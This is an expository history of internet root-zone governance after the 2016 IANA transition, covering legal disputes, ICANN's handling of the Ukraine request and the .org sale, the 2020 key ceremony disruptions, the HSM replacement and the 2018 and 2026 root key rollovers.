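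Some critics thought the transition changed too little. *Jurisdiction*, an essay on ICANN's legal home, predicted that ending the NTIA contract would increase the organisation's global legitimacy only "ever so marginally". ICANN would remain a California corporation, subject to American courts and to laws that other countries had no say in.

The essay cites a 2005 declaration by the Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus, which wanted ICANN to negotiate a "host country agreement" in place of its California incorporation. Such an agreement gives an organisation special legal status in the host country, often with some immunity from local courts. That could protect ICANN from an American order to act against another country's domain.

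Immunity could also protect ICANN from its own community. The Empowered Community can sue ICANN because California law recognises it and enforces ICANN's bylaws. Broad immunity would weaken the threat of a lawsuit, and moving ICANN abroad would subject it to another country's courts and politics. The 2005 declaration recognised part of the problem when it called on ICANN to keep the features of California incorporation that made it more accountable. The 2016 plan kept ICANN in California and relied on California law to make the community's new powers enforceable.

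### Was the root zone public property?

Under Article IV of the US Constitution, federal agencies need authority from Congress to dispose of government property. If the root zone belonged to the government, NTIA might have had no right to give it up without that authority. In a speech reproduced by Domain Name Wire (2016), one opponent accused the Obama administration of trying "to give away this valuable, critical property". The conservative site Daily Torch (2016) complained that NTIA had answered several parts of a freedom of information request without producing any legal analysis of the issue.

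GAO (2000) found no law that explicitly required the government to oversee the domain name system. Lawfare's *Legal Limits on the Transfer of Control to ICANN* points out that GAO also called the question of the Commerce Department's authority to transfer control "a difficult one to answer" and left open whether government property was involved.

Four Republican members of Congress, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, asked GAO to look again. Its opinion of 12 September 2016 considered each way in which the government might own the root zone file:

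- **Patents.** GAO found no government patents. Paul Mockapetris, a leading developer of the DNS, said that the contractors had considered seeking patents and decided against it.
- **Copyright.** The file is a plain list of facts. The Supreme Court had refused copyright protection to a telephone directory for that reason.
- **Trade secrets.** Anyone can download the file, and its value depends on people doing so.
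- **Common law property.** Ownership normally includes a right to exclude other people, and nobody appeared to have that right over the root zone.

The government did own some related things, though the transition would leave it with nearly all of them.

| Item | Government property? | Effect of the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Root zone file and the DNS as a whole | Unlikely | No property to transfer |
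| Rights to data and inventions under past contracts | Yes, where such rights exist | Government keeps them |
| The "InterNIC" service mark, licensed to ICANN | Yes | Government keeps it |
| Reports, binders and ten data cartridges delivered by contractors | Yes | Government keeps them |
| Right to have ICANN and Verisign continue their work | Yes, until the agreements end | Given up only if NTIA ends an agreement early, which it has authority to do |

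NTIA could let ICANN's contract expire, but Verisign owed the government its services until at least 30 November 2018. Releasing Verisign from its root zone work before then would mean disposing of government property, namely the right to those services. GAO concluded that existing law allowed this.

In *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on GAO Report*, Strickling (2016) thanked GAO on NTIA's behalf for its "thorough analysis", but the opinion was not a complete victory. GAO called the question a "case of first impression", meaning that no court had decided it, and could not obtain the early contracts under which researchers had created the DNS. It also took no position on whether the transition was wise. The opponents' main concern was control over what the official file contained. GAO said that Congress could still legislate if it wanted direct American oversight to continue.

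### The funding ban and the lawsuit

Congress had already tried to slow the transition by barring NTIA from using appropriated funds to give up the IANA role. The ban lasted through at least 30 September 2016, the final day of ICANN's contract. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* describes a House spending bill that would have extended the ban for another year. Cruz and his allies tried and failed to block the transition through a funding bill that September. Congress never voted to approve the transfer, and once the ban lapsed, NTIA only had to let the contract expire.

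On 29 September the Republican attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued NTIA and asked a federal court in Galveston, Texas, for an emergency order. According to Domain Incite's *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed*, they claimed the transition threatened free speech and the stability of .gov and .mil, the domains of the US government and military. NTIA replied that the states had waited until the last moment, even though it had announced in June that the plan met its criteria and on 16 August that it intended to let the contract expire.

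Judge George Hanks refused the request on 30 September, hours before the contract ended. In his written order, signed on 3 October, he found that the states had not shown that they were likely to win, that they faced a substantial threat of irreparable injury, that any such injury outweighed the harm to the United States, or that granting the request would be compatible with the public interest. He described their claims about future harm as "speculation" and "hearsay".

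Hanks (2016) also found a flaw in the evidence about ICANN's past conduct. Any harm ICANN had done to the states occurred under "the exact regulatory and oversight scheme" that they wanted to keep. That weakens any claim that NTIA's oversight had protected them, but ICANN might have behaved worse without it.

The states dropped the case on 14 October, as Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016) records. The judge had ruled only on emergency relief, so no court held a trial on the states' claims.

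### Ukraine's request and the Russian domains

A Ukrainian request in 2022 tested the fear that governments would bend ICANN to their purposes. On 28 February, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, ICANN received a letter from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduces his appeal for "strict sanctions" in the domain name system. The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand* reports that he wanted .ru, its Cyrillic counterpart .рф, and the Soviet-era .su revoked.

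Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused two days later. Marby (2022) lists two further requests, to revoke security certificates issued to websites in those domains and to shut down root servers in Russia. He replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its mission did not include punishing anyone or restricting access to parts of the internet. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, he added that ICANN existed to make sure the internet worked, "not for its coordination role to be used to stop it from working".

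Olive (2022) told community leaders in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* that ICANN had a limited role in country domains, mostly validating requests from the country concerned, and could not act against a country on its own.

That statement is about ICANN's rules more than its technical abilities. ICANN does not issue website certificates, and the root servers have many independent operators. But PTI and Verisign could have removed the Russian entries from the root zone without a key ceremony, and Marby refused to start that process. After the removal, names in those domains would have stopped working for ordinary users as stored records expired.

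ICANN's refusal to act for Ukraine against Russia counts against the prediction that it would yield to political pressure once NTIA's oversight ended. Ukraine had wide sympathy, and refusing its request even though Russia benefited made ICANN's claim to neutrality more credible.

Ukraine had little leverage over ICANN, though. It could not prosecute ICANN's staff, freeze its funds or change the law under which it operates. The United States could do all of these things, but there is no public sign that it asked ICANN to remove the Russian domains. The case also does not show that the new system performed better than the old, because ICANN could have refused the same request before 2016, and NTIA would never have received a change to approve.

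### The .org sale

Two years earlier, a proposed sale had tested whether anybody could restrain ICANN and the companies it regulates. The Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit, runs .org, which many charities use. In November 2019 its parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion (Murphy 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). Under the deal, PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt.

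PIR's contracts required ICANN's consent to the sale, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. Protesters gathered outside ICANN's Los Angeles offices, ICANN received more than 30 letters, and its board held a public forum. In January 2020 California's attorney general subpoenaed information. In a letter of 15 April, published as OnlineDomain's *California Attorney General slams ICANN, ISOC and PIR* (2020), he urged ICANN to reject the sale and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and the non-profit community.

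ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April, and its *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives the main reasons. PIR would have had to repay a large loan that benefited the investors and the Internet Society, not .org. Ethos had never run a registry, and PIR would not disclose each investor's exact stake. To reassure .org's users, PIR had offered limits on price increases until 2027 and a "Stewardship Council" with a veto over certain policies. But PIR's board would have approved the council's members, and ICANN would have had to enforce protections that PIR's non-profit structure already provided.

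The attorney general's letter may have led the board to refuse, or it may have strengthened a decision the board was already close to making. He supervises California's charities and claims the power to sue ICANN if it departs from its stated purposes. The board wrote that his letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome". The board had already spent months questioning PIR and had its own reasons to refuse, but it also had an interest in presenting the decision as independent.

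Ethos said that the refusal set "a dangerous precedent with broad industry implications". Some opponents of the transition had expected ICANN to serve the registry industry. The refusal was evidence against that view, since it blocked one of the largest deals in the industry's history.

The dispute over the proposed sale of PIR, which runs .org, was weak evidence for the new accountability system. The Empowered Community can reject budgets and remove directors, but it has no vote on who may own a registry. Pressure on ICANN came from public protest and from a state official whose authority over ICANN predated the transition. The dispute also provides little evidence about the effects of losing NTIA's approvals, because PIR would have kept running .org under new ownership and the sale need not have changed the root zone.

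### A sceptic's review after five years

A 2021 Lawfare article revisited the 2016 predictions by examining the .org sale, ICANN's review of its California jurisdiction, price increases for .com names and a dispute over the auction of .web. It concluded that the fear of excessive government influence had proved unwarranted, that the technical system still worked, and that ICANN's failures had been commercial.

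The author concluded that the worry about accountability had been right, and that ICANN had become more insular and "increasingly unconstrained by stakeholder influence and review". This judgment calls for some caution, because the author disclosed having long-standing consulting clients with interests in the DNS and having testified against an immediate transfer. The finding about governments is more persuasive because it contradicts the author's earlier prediction.

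Some supporters of the transition also thought ICANN's governance needed reviewing. Drazek, Carter and colleagues (2022), in *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency*, called the transition's fifth anniversary an important opportunity to assess it. Their group included a Verisign employee and Milton Mueller, whose Internet Governance Project had wanted American oversight removed since 2007. The Empowered Community is still not known to have removed a director or rejected a budget. The threat of its powers may have been enough, or the powers may be too hard to use.

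### American law after the transition

Congress or a US court could still bind the people who maintain the root zone, even though the contract has ended and NTIA no longer approves their work. ICANN, PTI and Verisign are all American, and both root key facilities are in the United States.

Sanctions are the most common example. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can forbid Americans to provide services to listed governments, companies and people without a licence. ICANN must obey these rules like any other American organisation, so it may need a licence to sign a contract with a registry in a sanctioned country, even if the registry meets all of ICANN's requirements. When Marby told Ukraine that ICANN had no authority to levy sanctions, he was talking about ICANN imposing its own, not about whether it must obey those of the United States.

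Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran, Syria and North Korea tried to collect by taking over those countries' top-level domains. In *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, decided two months before the transition, a US federal appeals court assumed that such domains could count as property but refused to hand them over because doing so would harm people outside the dispute. The court did not hold that the root zone was beyond its power.

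No case since 2016 has gone further. Critics of California jurisdiction worried most that the US government would order the removal of a rival country's domain or bar PTI from updating that domain's records. ICANN's refusal of Ukraine's request to revoke Russia's top-level domains gives little guidance about how it would respond to a US order, since refusing one could expose its staff and assets to legal penalties.

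### Attempts to reopen the settlement

The most direct official challenge came in 2018. For months, Cruz had held up David Redl's nomination to lead NTIA because he disliked Redl's answers about the transition. Documents disclosed that January suggested Redl had promised Cruz a panel of experts to study ways of "unwinding" the transition, according to an article by Kane and Mueller that Kane (2018) attached to a submission to NTIA.

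In June 2018, NTIA asked the public, "Should the IANA Stewardship Transition be unwound?" Murphy (2018), in *US asks if it should take back control over ICANN*, found the wording surprisingly direct. The Internet Governance Project said Cruz had forced NTIA to ask the question. The Internet Architecture Board, which speaks for a direct customer of the IANA services, answered no (IAB, 2018). Kane and Mueller also opposed a reversal. NTIA did not take back its role.

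The episode partly tested the claim that the United States could never recover what it gave up. NTIA could not revive the old arrangement on its own, because the contract had expired and ICANN would have had to agree to a new one. Congress could try to impose oversight by law, since ICANN and Verisign are American. Other countries' acceptance of that control would be harder to recover than the control itself, because foreign governments and network operators might respond by no longer using the root zone that ICANN publishes.

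There is no public sign that the United States government formally tried to reverse the transition in 2025 or 2026. ICANN's board still has 16 voting members and four non-voting liaisons, including one from the Governmental Advisory Committee, according to ICANN (2026). CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) argues that bodies like ICANN remain formally intact while national security policy increasingly limits what they can decide. If that is right, a government could gain influence over the root without reopening the 2016 settlement.

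A dispute over the root servers could be a harder test. NASA, the US Defense Department and the US Army each run one of the 13. In early 2026 ICANN was considering a new governance structure in which a council could revoke an operator's status. *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*, by a writer with more than 25 years in ICANN's community, warned that the Trump administration would not accept this. The writer also doubted that, during a military operation, the administration would follow a proposed rule forbidding operators to publish an altered root zone.

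DNSSEC would limit the effect of an altered copy of the root zone, since forging answers for signed domains would normally also require the zone signing key (ZSK), which is held by Verisign, an American company.

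## Failed locks, a pandemic and obsolete hardware, 2020 to 2026

A faulty lock delayed a key ceremony in February 2020. Until then, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), IANA's staff had solved every problem on the day it arose and had never needed the spare day they keep after each ceremony. In April 2020, the pandemic kept the crypto officers from travelling. None of the disputes over ICANN's oversight is known to have delayed a ceremony.

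### The safe that would not open

IANA planned ceremony 40 for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, staff began replacing the safes' locks with a newer model. One safe would not open. Its lock indicated that the combination was right, but the bolt did not move. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) described it as the main safe, with some of the signing equipment inside.

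IANA postponed the ceremony. Staff could not see into the safe, so they had to guess what had broken, and a wrong guess could have made the problem worse because the lock and the safe both resist tampering. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) announced that the ceremony might move to the duplicate facility in Culpeper. The next day he briefed the community representatives on a repair plan, as he reported in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020).

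A locksmith drilled into the lock for about 20 hours over 14 and 15 February, until he could remove the bolt. The drilling set off mechanisms that made the lock harder to open. Staff took turns guarding the room. Once they had fitted a new lock, the ceremony began at 5 p.m. on 15 February, just over three days late.

Verisign did not need the new signatures until 1 April, more than six weeks later, and on IANA's present schedule the stored signatures would have lasted until about 11 April. The officers' flights home were a more immediate problem. If too many officers left, IANA would have had to bring three back on another date.

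PTI had already planned for the emergency measure it used, so no rule had to change. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) includes annotated scripts of the work on the lock and footage from three cameras for both days of drilling. IANA invites available representatives to watch such maintenance. Davies thanked volunteers for supporting the staff "around the clock", but that does not prove that an outsider watched all 20 hours.

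A skilled person could open the lock given two days, but could not hide the work. Davies described undetected entry as the main threat IANA designs against, because IANA can replace the root key if it knows someone has broken in.

### Four options for ceremony 41

IANA had planned ceremony 41 for 23 April 2020 in Culpeper. By the end of March some participants had withdrawn, for personal reasons or because of government or employer restrictions, and others could not get flights. Spreading the officers around the world makes collusion harder, but Davies called it "basically your worst enemy" in this kind of emergency.

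On 16 April ICANN's board approved a plan with four options, set out in ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020).

| Option | Who would take part in person | What would lead to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A. Culpeper on 23 April | The normal minimum, including three officers | PTI's president doubts that the ceremony can go ahead |
| B. Culpeper on another date | People based in the United States, including three officers | ICANN's president doubts that it can go ahead, or it cannot take place by 8 May |
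| C. El Segundo | Staff and contractors from the Los Angeles area, without the required officers | No ceremony is possible by 19 June, and the board agrees to move on |
| D. Stop signing the root zone | Nobody | None; this is the last resort |

Only three of Culpeper's seven officers lived in the United States, and option B would have failed if any of the three could not come. Under option D, ICANN would have had to persuade resolver operators around the world to turn off validation at short notice. The board saw a high risk of widespread outages and lasting damage to trust in DNSSEC. If ICANN neither held a ceremony nor stopped signing, validation would begin to fail in July.

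ICANN chose option C. Every director present voted for the plan, but preparations had started before the vote. The policy committee of PTI and ICANN representatives had changed the practice statement on 6 April to permit it. On 14 April, Davies told regular participants that he was already working with four officers to send their credentials to Los Angeles, subject to approval by the board and executives (*Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020).

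### The officers' keys and the staff in the room

Four of El Segundo's seven officers sent in their deposit box keys, one more than the HSM's threshold required. Each officer wrapped the key in opaque material, sealed it in a tamper-evident bag and sent it to a different employee. Staff were to open the bags only during the ceremony, so that the officers could check on video that their keys had arrived untouched. Afterwards the four employees would return the keys separately by courier.

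IANA had also considered drilling three deposit boxes. It had previously drilled the boxes of two representatives who resigned, but The Register reported that the trouble with the safe in February made it prefer to use the post.

According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people were in the facility, all of whom worked for PTI or ICANN. The officers joined a private video call and could interrupt with questions or objections. The outside auditor also watched remotely. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) contains the usual scripts, logs and footage, and a document answering questions about the pandemic measures.

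Activating the HSM still took three cards, so the technical threshold was unchanged. But the officers could no longer inspect the bags and seals by hand, and an officer who became suspicious could only have asked the staff to stop, rather than taking their key and leaving. Dividing the keys among four employees made theft by any one of them harder, but offered less protection against an instruction from the organisations that employed them all.

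### Nine months of signatures

Staff put off less urgent work, including introducing a new HSM and replacing two representatives. They signed keys for three quarters (July 2020 to March 2021) instead of one, so that IANA would not need another ceremony until about February 2021. The *Minutes* (2020) of an ICANN board committee record that IANA first planned to sign for six months but chose nine after hearing from the community.

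ICANN kept the later signatures and gave them to Verisign on the normal schedule. Pavez (2020), who managed cryptographic keys at IANA, announced the last transfer on 16 November.

Signing so far ahead required Verisign to have the zone signing keys for all three quarters ready by April and to protect some of them for months longer than usual. A thief who obtained a future key and the signed set containing it could have used them once the set became valid. The officers also lost two chances to withhold their cooperation. Verisign's 2008 proposal to sign a year's key sets at once would have had a similar effect permanently.

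The key management policy changed on 7 April to allow the extra signatures. IANA's current edition normally forbids any signature that expires more than 180 days ahead. For a ceremony on 23 April 2020, that limit would fall on 20 October, so the signatures for the last two quarters needed an exception. The policy now attaches several conditions to such exceptions:

- There must be reasonable concern that later ceremonies cannot take place on time.
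- PTI and Verisign must agree, and the executive management of each must approve.
- PTI must keep the extra signatures until every signature in the set is within the 180-day limit.
- It must store them securely, using a key management facility and an offsite location.

The policy's change log dates the rules on storage and management approval to 4 November 2020, more than six months after staff made the signatures and 12 days before ICANN released the last of them. The board had said in its April resolution that ICANN would hold them "securely", but not where or how. Outsiders could see from the published logs that the signatures existed, but had much less information about how ICANN was protecting them.

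ICANN designed the emergency format for one ceremony but continued to use it. In December 2020, the board authorised its use throughout 2021 (ICANN, *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies*, 2020). Ceremony 42 in February 2021 produced another nine months of signatures. According to Arends's *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (2026), normal face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022.

### Did the pandemic ceremonies preserve trust?

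On a favourable reading, the system kept working because ICANN had time to spare and acted openly. Signatures already in storage gave it until July to find a fix. Staff consulted the officers, the auditor, Verisign and several technical mailing lists, then published the plan and showed the ceremony live. Four officers chose to lend their keys, and the root zone stayed signed. ICANN later called the feedback "universally positive", though this is the operator's own summary and some people had objected beforehand.

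Those objections support a less favourable reading, that ICANN showed it could proceed without its custodians in the room. They came up in late March on a DNS operators' mailing list, in the thread *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*. Sergey Myasoedov argued that the representatives were the only source of confidence in the key and that using it without them would damage trust. Davies (2020) replied that confidence also came from an outside audit and a process that anyone could watch.

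Warren Kumari, a former reserve representative, pointed out that even if staff drilled the boxes and everyone agreed that the ceremony had gone perfectly, the staff would still have the keys to the new locks after the cameras stopped. Numbered seals might help, but the same staff would sign them. Kisteleki (2020) agreed that nobody could prove good conduct afterwards, so some trust was unavoidable.

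Borrowing the officers' own keys and returning them largely avoided Kumari's problem. However, this worked because the officers cooperated, and drilling was still possible if they had not. The organisations that ran the ceremony had also written and approved the exception and supplied everyone in the room.

The pandemic was also an easy test of trust in one respect, because everyone involved wanted the ceremony to succeed. Anyone could check that the officers had an innocent reason for being absent. If they had stayed away because they distrusted ICANN, the same staff-only ceremony would have looked like an attempt to override them, even on camera.

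The experience prompted ideas for a different design, but in 2026 the officers still travel to the same two American facilities. Hallam-Baker (2020) proposed threshold signatures, which would let custodians in separate places contribute to a signature without meeting. He estimated that certified hardware would take at least five years. Davies, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, considered additional facilities, but each would be another site to defend and would stand unused for longer between ceremonies. He also considered a standby key that resolvers would trust in advance. IANA would have to keep it apart from the main key, so that one disaster could not disable both, and find a way to protect it equally well.

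### Dan Kaminsky's share and the new custodians

Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, held the seventh recovery share from 2010 until his death in 2021. ICANN's list of representatives does not record what happened to the share. Losing it would not have exposed the storage master key or prevented its recovery. A second permanent loss would have left only the minimum number of shares needed for recovery, and IANA's policy requires a recovery procedure for that case.

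David Lawrence took over Kaminsky's post in 2022. IANA's list of ceremonies shows no reissue of the share holders' cards before April 2024, which suggests but does not confirm that Lawrence received Kaminsky's card. That month, staff replaced two other share holders and reissued the holders' credentials, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024).

Old cards can remain a risk after IANA issues new ones. If IANA split the same master key again with a new random polynomial, an old share would not work with new ones, but any five old shares would still recover the key. IANA would then need to account for the old cards, including Kaminsky's, or replace the master key.

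The pandemic also delayed the replacement of living custodians. The two changes planned for April 2020 did not take place then, and the next replacements on IANA's list are from May 2022. From then until February 2025, IANA replaced 13 representatives at nine ceremonies, never more than two at one ceremony, so newcomers served alongside people who knew what a normal ceremony looked like.

### A key tied to one manufacturer

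On 6 March 2023 the British manufacturer Ultra Intelligence & Communications (2023) announced that within a year it would stop selling the KeyperPLUS, the HSM that protected the root key. The company had no successor product. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explained that a Keyper could not export a private key to another manufacturer's device. This made the key harder to steal, but it also kept ICANN from moving the key when the supplier left the market.

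IANA had just announced plans to generate a new root key for use from about 2025 to 2029. It generated the key on 27 April 2023, even though the key might never enter service. Davies argued that not generating it would leave IANA with fewer options. In July, staff copied the key to El Segundo. IANA also bought spare Keypers and looked into replacing the batteries in old ones, hoping to keep them working for at least five more years.

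ICANN's *Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) announced a different module, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7. The 2023 key could not be moved to it, so ICANN abandoned that key before using it to sign anything for the root zone. Staff generated another key on the new hardware in Culpeper on 26 April 2024, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024) records its import at El Segundo that July. The pandemic and the hardware change helped delay a key replacement planned for 2021 until October 2026.

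The existing key kept working throughout, but the hardware requirement became less strict. IANA had chosen the Keyper partly because it was the only viable device certified at level 4, the highest level of the American government standard FIPS 140-2. Since March 2024 the policy has also accepted level 3 of the newer FIPS 140-3, including for a device still under review. The policy's public change log mentions the new level. The lower certification level makes the safes, cameras and people around the HSM more important.

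The new arrangement still depends on a single supplier. IANA backs up a Luna's keys to other Luna devices, so if Thales left the market, ICANN might again need a new root key. Verisign announced in its *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* that it, too, would move from Keyper to Thales, starting on 1 July 2025. A serious flaw in Thales's products could therefore affect both the key signing key and the zone signing key, as a flaw in the Keyper could have before.

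IANA has since begun disposing of the Keypers. It destroyed two from Culpeper, 5E and 6E, at the time of ceremony 61 in April 2026, and completed the planned destruction of two more, 5W and 6W, in El Segundo that August. IANA published certificates confirming the destruction of all four devices' critical components. The August ceremony's equipment log comes from another Keyper, 7W, which staff still needed because the old root key would remain in service until October.

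## Replacing the root key in 2018 and 2026

On 11 October 2026, KSK-2024 replaced KSK-2017, which had signed the root's key sets for eight years. Crypto officers and staff had already made the new signatures at the August ceremony. The change's success depended on the operators of validating resolvers, who take no part in ceremonies. Each resolver needed the new public key among its trust anchors, or it would reject the root's keys and return errors. ICANN could publish the key and urge operators to adopt it, but could not install it for them.

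### How a resolver learns a new root key

The owner of an ordinary zone replaces its KSK by giving the parent zone the new key's fingerprint. The root has no parent, so resolvers have to get its new key another way. Verisign's early report on the replacement, which CircleID republished, lists software updates, manual configuration and an automatic procedure defined in RFC 5011.

The automatic procedure relies on the old key to vouch for the new one. These are its stages, with IANA's dates for the current replacement:

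1. **Publication (11 January 2025).** The new public key appears in the root's key set, and the old KSK signs the whole set.
2. **Waiting.** A resolver that receives this set checks the old KSK's signature, records the new key as a candidate and starts a 30-day timer. If a validly signed set arrives without the candidate, the resolver drops it and has to start again.
3. **Trust (from 10 February 2025).** If the candidate is still in the set when the timer ends, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors. It then accepts signatures from either KSK.
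4. **Switch (11 October 2026).** The new KSK signs the key set and the old one stops.
5. **Revocation (11 January 2027).** The old key appears with a mark that revokes it, and signs the set again to prove that the mark is genuine. Resolvers that follow the procedure stop trusting the old key immediately and permanently.
6. **Removal (22 March 2027).** The old key leaves the set.

The wait can be longer than 30 days if resolvers may store the key set for longer than that. It is meant to ensure that a resolver has validated at least two key sets containing the new key before accepting it, according to the passage of the standard quoted in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026). The old key has to sign its own revocation, so the ceremony planned for 12 November 2026 must use both root keys.

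According to slides by Arends, three widely used resolvers (Unbound, Knot Resolver and BIND) learn new keys through RFC 5011, while PowerDNS Recursor relies on keys built into the software. All four had releases containing KSK-2024 by January 2025, so an operator who installed updates regularly would have had the key well before it started signing.

The automatic procedure can also fail without the operator noticing. Root.cz's Czech news report *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warned that a resolver might lose its saved state, including its record of the new key, during a migration or upgrade. A resolver may also lack permission to write to the directory where it stores keys. In both cases it would keep working normally until the old key stopped signing.

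### A stolen key and its successor

RFC 5011 assumes that only the rightful custodians can sign with the old key. If a thief had a copy, resolvers could not tell the thief's replacement key from IANA's, because the old key would have signed both.

Suppose the thief also controlled the connection between one internet provider's resolver and the root servers. The thief could add their own key to a key set, sign the set with the stolen KSK, and send it to the resolver, which would start its 30-day timer. A single genuine key set would cancel the process, so the thief would have to intercept every relevant reply until the timer ended. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) also notes that a forger would need to keep control for more than a month.

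The wait therefore protects well against a brief attack on many resolvers, but poorly against someone who permanently controls a network. After the 30 days, a resolver on that network would accept the thief's own key as a trust anchor. Revoking the stolen KSK would not remove that key, so someone would have to delete it from the resolver by hand.

The thief could also revoke the stolen key, because revocation requires only that key's own signature and has no waiting period. A resolver that trusted no other root key would then reject genuine answers.

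A standby key reduces this danger. From February 2025, resolvers that had adopted KSK-2024 trusted two keys, so IANA could have switched to it early if someone had stolen KSK-2017. IANA plans to replace the key about every three years and to publish each successor about two years before it takes over, which leaves roughly a year in each cycle without a standby. If a theft were discovered during that year, IANA would have to distribute a replacement through software updates and its website, where it publishes the trust anchors in a separately signed file. Those channels use keys and certificates that are independent of the root KSK.

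### Asking resolvers which keys they trust

ICANN cannot inspect other people's resolvers, so it needs some other indication of how many are ready for the new key. Engineers have developed two methods, and Geoff Huston of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes the weaknesses of both in *Rolling the root key*.

In the older method, RFC 8145, a resolver reports its trust anchors to the root servers. It can do this by querying a name such as _ta-4f66-9728, which lists the identifying numbers of KSK-2017 and KSK-2024 in hexadecimal. Root server operators can collect these signals from their query logs.

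The signals do not show whether a resolver serves millions of customers or only its owner's laptop. Some resolvers send no signal, so they are not counted. A query may also pass through other machines on its way to the root, so the address it arrives from may not belong to the resolver that sent it.

The signals can be hard to interpret. In March 2025 about 0.5% of reporting resolvers still listed KSK-2010, which IANA had revoked in 2019. By July 2026 the share was about 3.5%, according to a post on Verisign's blog. Old software on newly installed machines, or a change in which resolvers sent signals, seems a better explanation than many operators deciding to trust a long-retired key.

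RFC 8509, the "sentinel" method, sends the answer back to the person who asked. A tester looks up a name with a special label. If the label begins "root-key-sentinel-is-ta" and ends with a key's number, a resolver that supports the method returns the address only if it trusts that key. A "not-ta" label reverses the rule. By adding a name with a deliberately bad signature, testers can separate four kinds of resolver, as set out in the slides *That KSK Roll* (2018):

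| Resolver | "is-ta" name | "not-ta" name | Badly signed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates and trusts the key | Address | Error | Error |
| Validates but does not trust the key | Error | Address | Error |
| Validates but does not support the test | Address | Address | Error |
| Does not validate | Address | Address | Address |

APNIC runs these tests through online advertisements. A browser that displays the advertisement tries to load the test names, and the results estimate the number of users instead of machines.

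The results are very noisy. When a resolver returns an error, the user's device usually tries another resolver if it has one, and the second may behave differently. On 20 April 2026, APNIC made the test for KSK-2024 stricter by adding a "not-ta" name, so that a user's resolvers had to give the right result for both names. Among users behind validating resolvers, the share who appeared to trust the key then fell from 17% to 12%. Another 7% appeared not to trust it. Some users' results were inconsistent, showing clear support for the sentinel in the test for KSK-2017 and none in the test for KSK-2024.

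Signals to the root servers suggested that about 90% of reporting resolvers had adopted KSK-2024 within weeks of its publication. Huston called his results improbable and thought they gave no firm basis for saying how many resolvers had learned the key. He expected the October change to depend on trust that developers had implemented the standard correctly.

### Why ICANN waited a year in 2017

ICANN had planned to replace the root key for the first time in October 2017. In the months beforehand, engineers began collecting RFC 8145 signals, a then-new way for resolvers to report which root keys they trusted. Some resolvers reported keys the root had never used. Signals from the same address might also list the new key on one occasion and only the old key on another, which could happen if several resolvers shared the address.

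ICANN postponed the change for a year. Duane Wessels of Verisign and Roy Arends of ICANN write on Verisign's blog that some resolvers probably had the new key even though their signals suggested otherwise. The engineers used the extra time to study the data and contact software developers who had neglected to add the new key to their programs. They also reached resolver operators who seemed not to be using it.

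The postponement was a reasonable response to uncertain evidence because waiting carried little risk. No one had reported a theft of the old key, and it could keep signing for another year. An early switch might have cut off users whose providers had never heard of the root KSK. Waiting would have been riskier if somebody had stolen the key, because each month of delay would have given the thief more time to use it.

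No one can know whether replacing the key on the original date would have gone badly. The few problems in 2018 might mean that ICANN had been too cautious, or that the year of outreach had worked.

### The change of October 2018

The root zone started using KSK-2017 on 11 October 2018. Resolvers may store the root's key set for 48 hours, so they did not all receive the new signature at once. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) reproduces measurements from a worldwide network of probes, in which the new signature gradually replaced the old one over those two days. A resolver without the new key could therefore work on the first day and fail on the second.

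Four days after the change, ICANN reported only minor disruption. Wessels and Arends acknowledge a few failures that organisations could have prevented by preparing better, but say there was no sign that the mechanisms themselves had malfunctioned. They cite ICANN's review and a peer-reviewed study, *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, both published in 2019. Wessels and Arends work for the two organisations that manage the root's keys, so they have an interest in the change being seen as a success, but a widespread failure would have been difficult to hide.

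*Measuring the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) described how Eir, an Irish internet provider, lost track of the key, and listed networks where the measured rate of validation fell during the change. Such a fall may mean that an operator switched validation off, deliberately or as an emergency repair. It could also reflect a temporary fault or chance variation in who saw the advertisements used for the measurement.

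A network that switches off validation no longer appears in outage counts, so a low count does not show how much validation was lost because of the key change.

### The change of October 2026

KSK-2024 was in the root zone for 21 months before it started signing. ICANN published it that early partly because it wanted a standby key. The long wait also gave operators time to replace old software.

Adoption of the new key followed nearly the same curve as in the first replacement, except that the first had a temporary dip. Signals for the new key increased sharply in February 2025, when the 30-day timers ended, and by July 2026 more than 95% of reporting resolvers listed it.

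More users were exposed to the 2026 change than to the one in 2018. Shortly before the 2018 change, *That KSK Roll* estimated that 16% of users had resolvers that validated DNSSEC. By 2026 Huston's estimate was 35%, so even a small percentage of unprepared resolvers could now affect many people.

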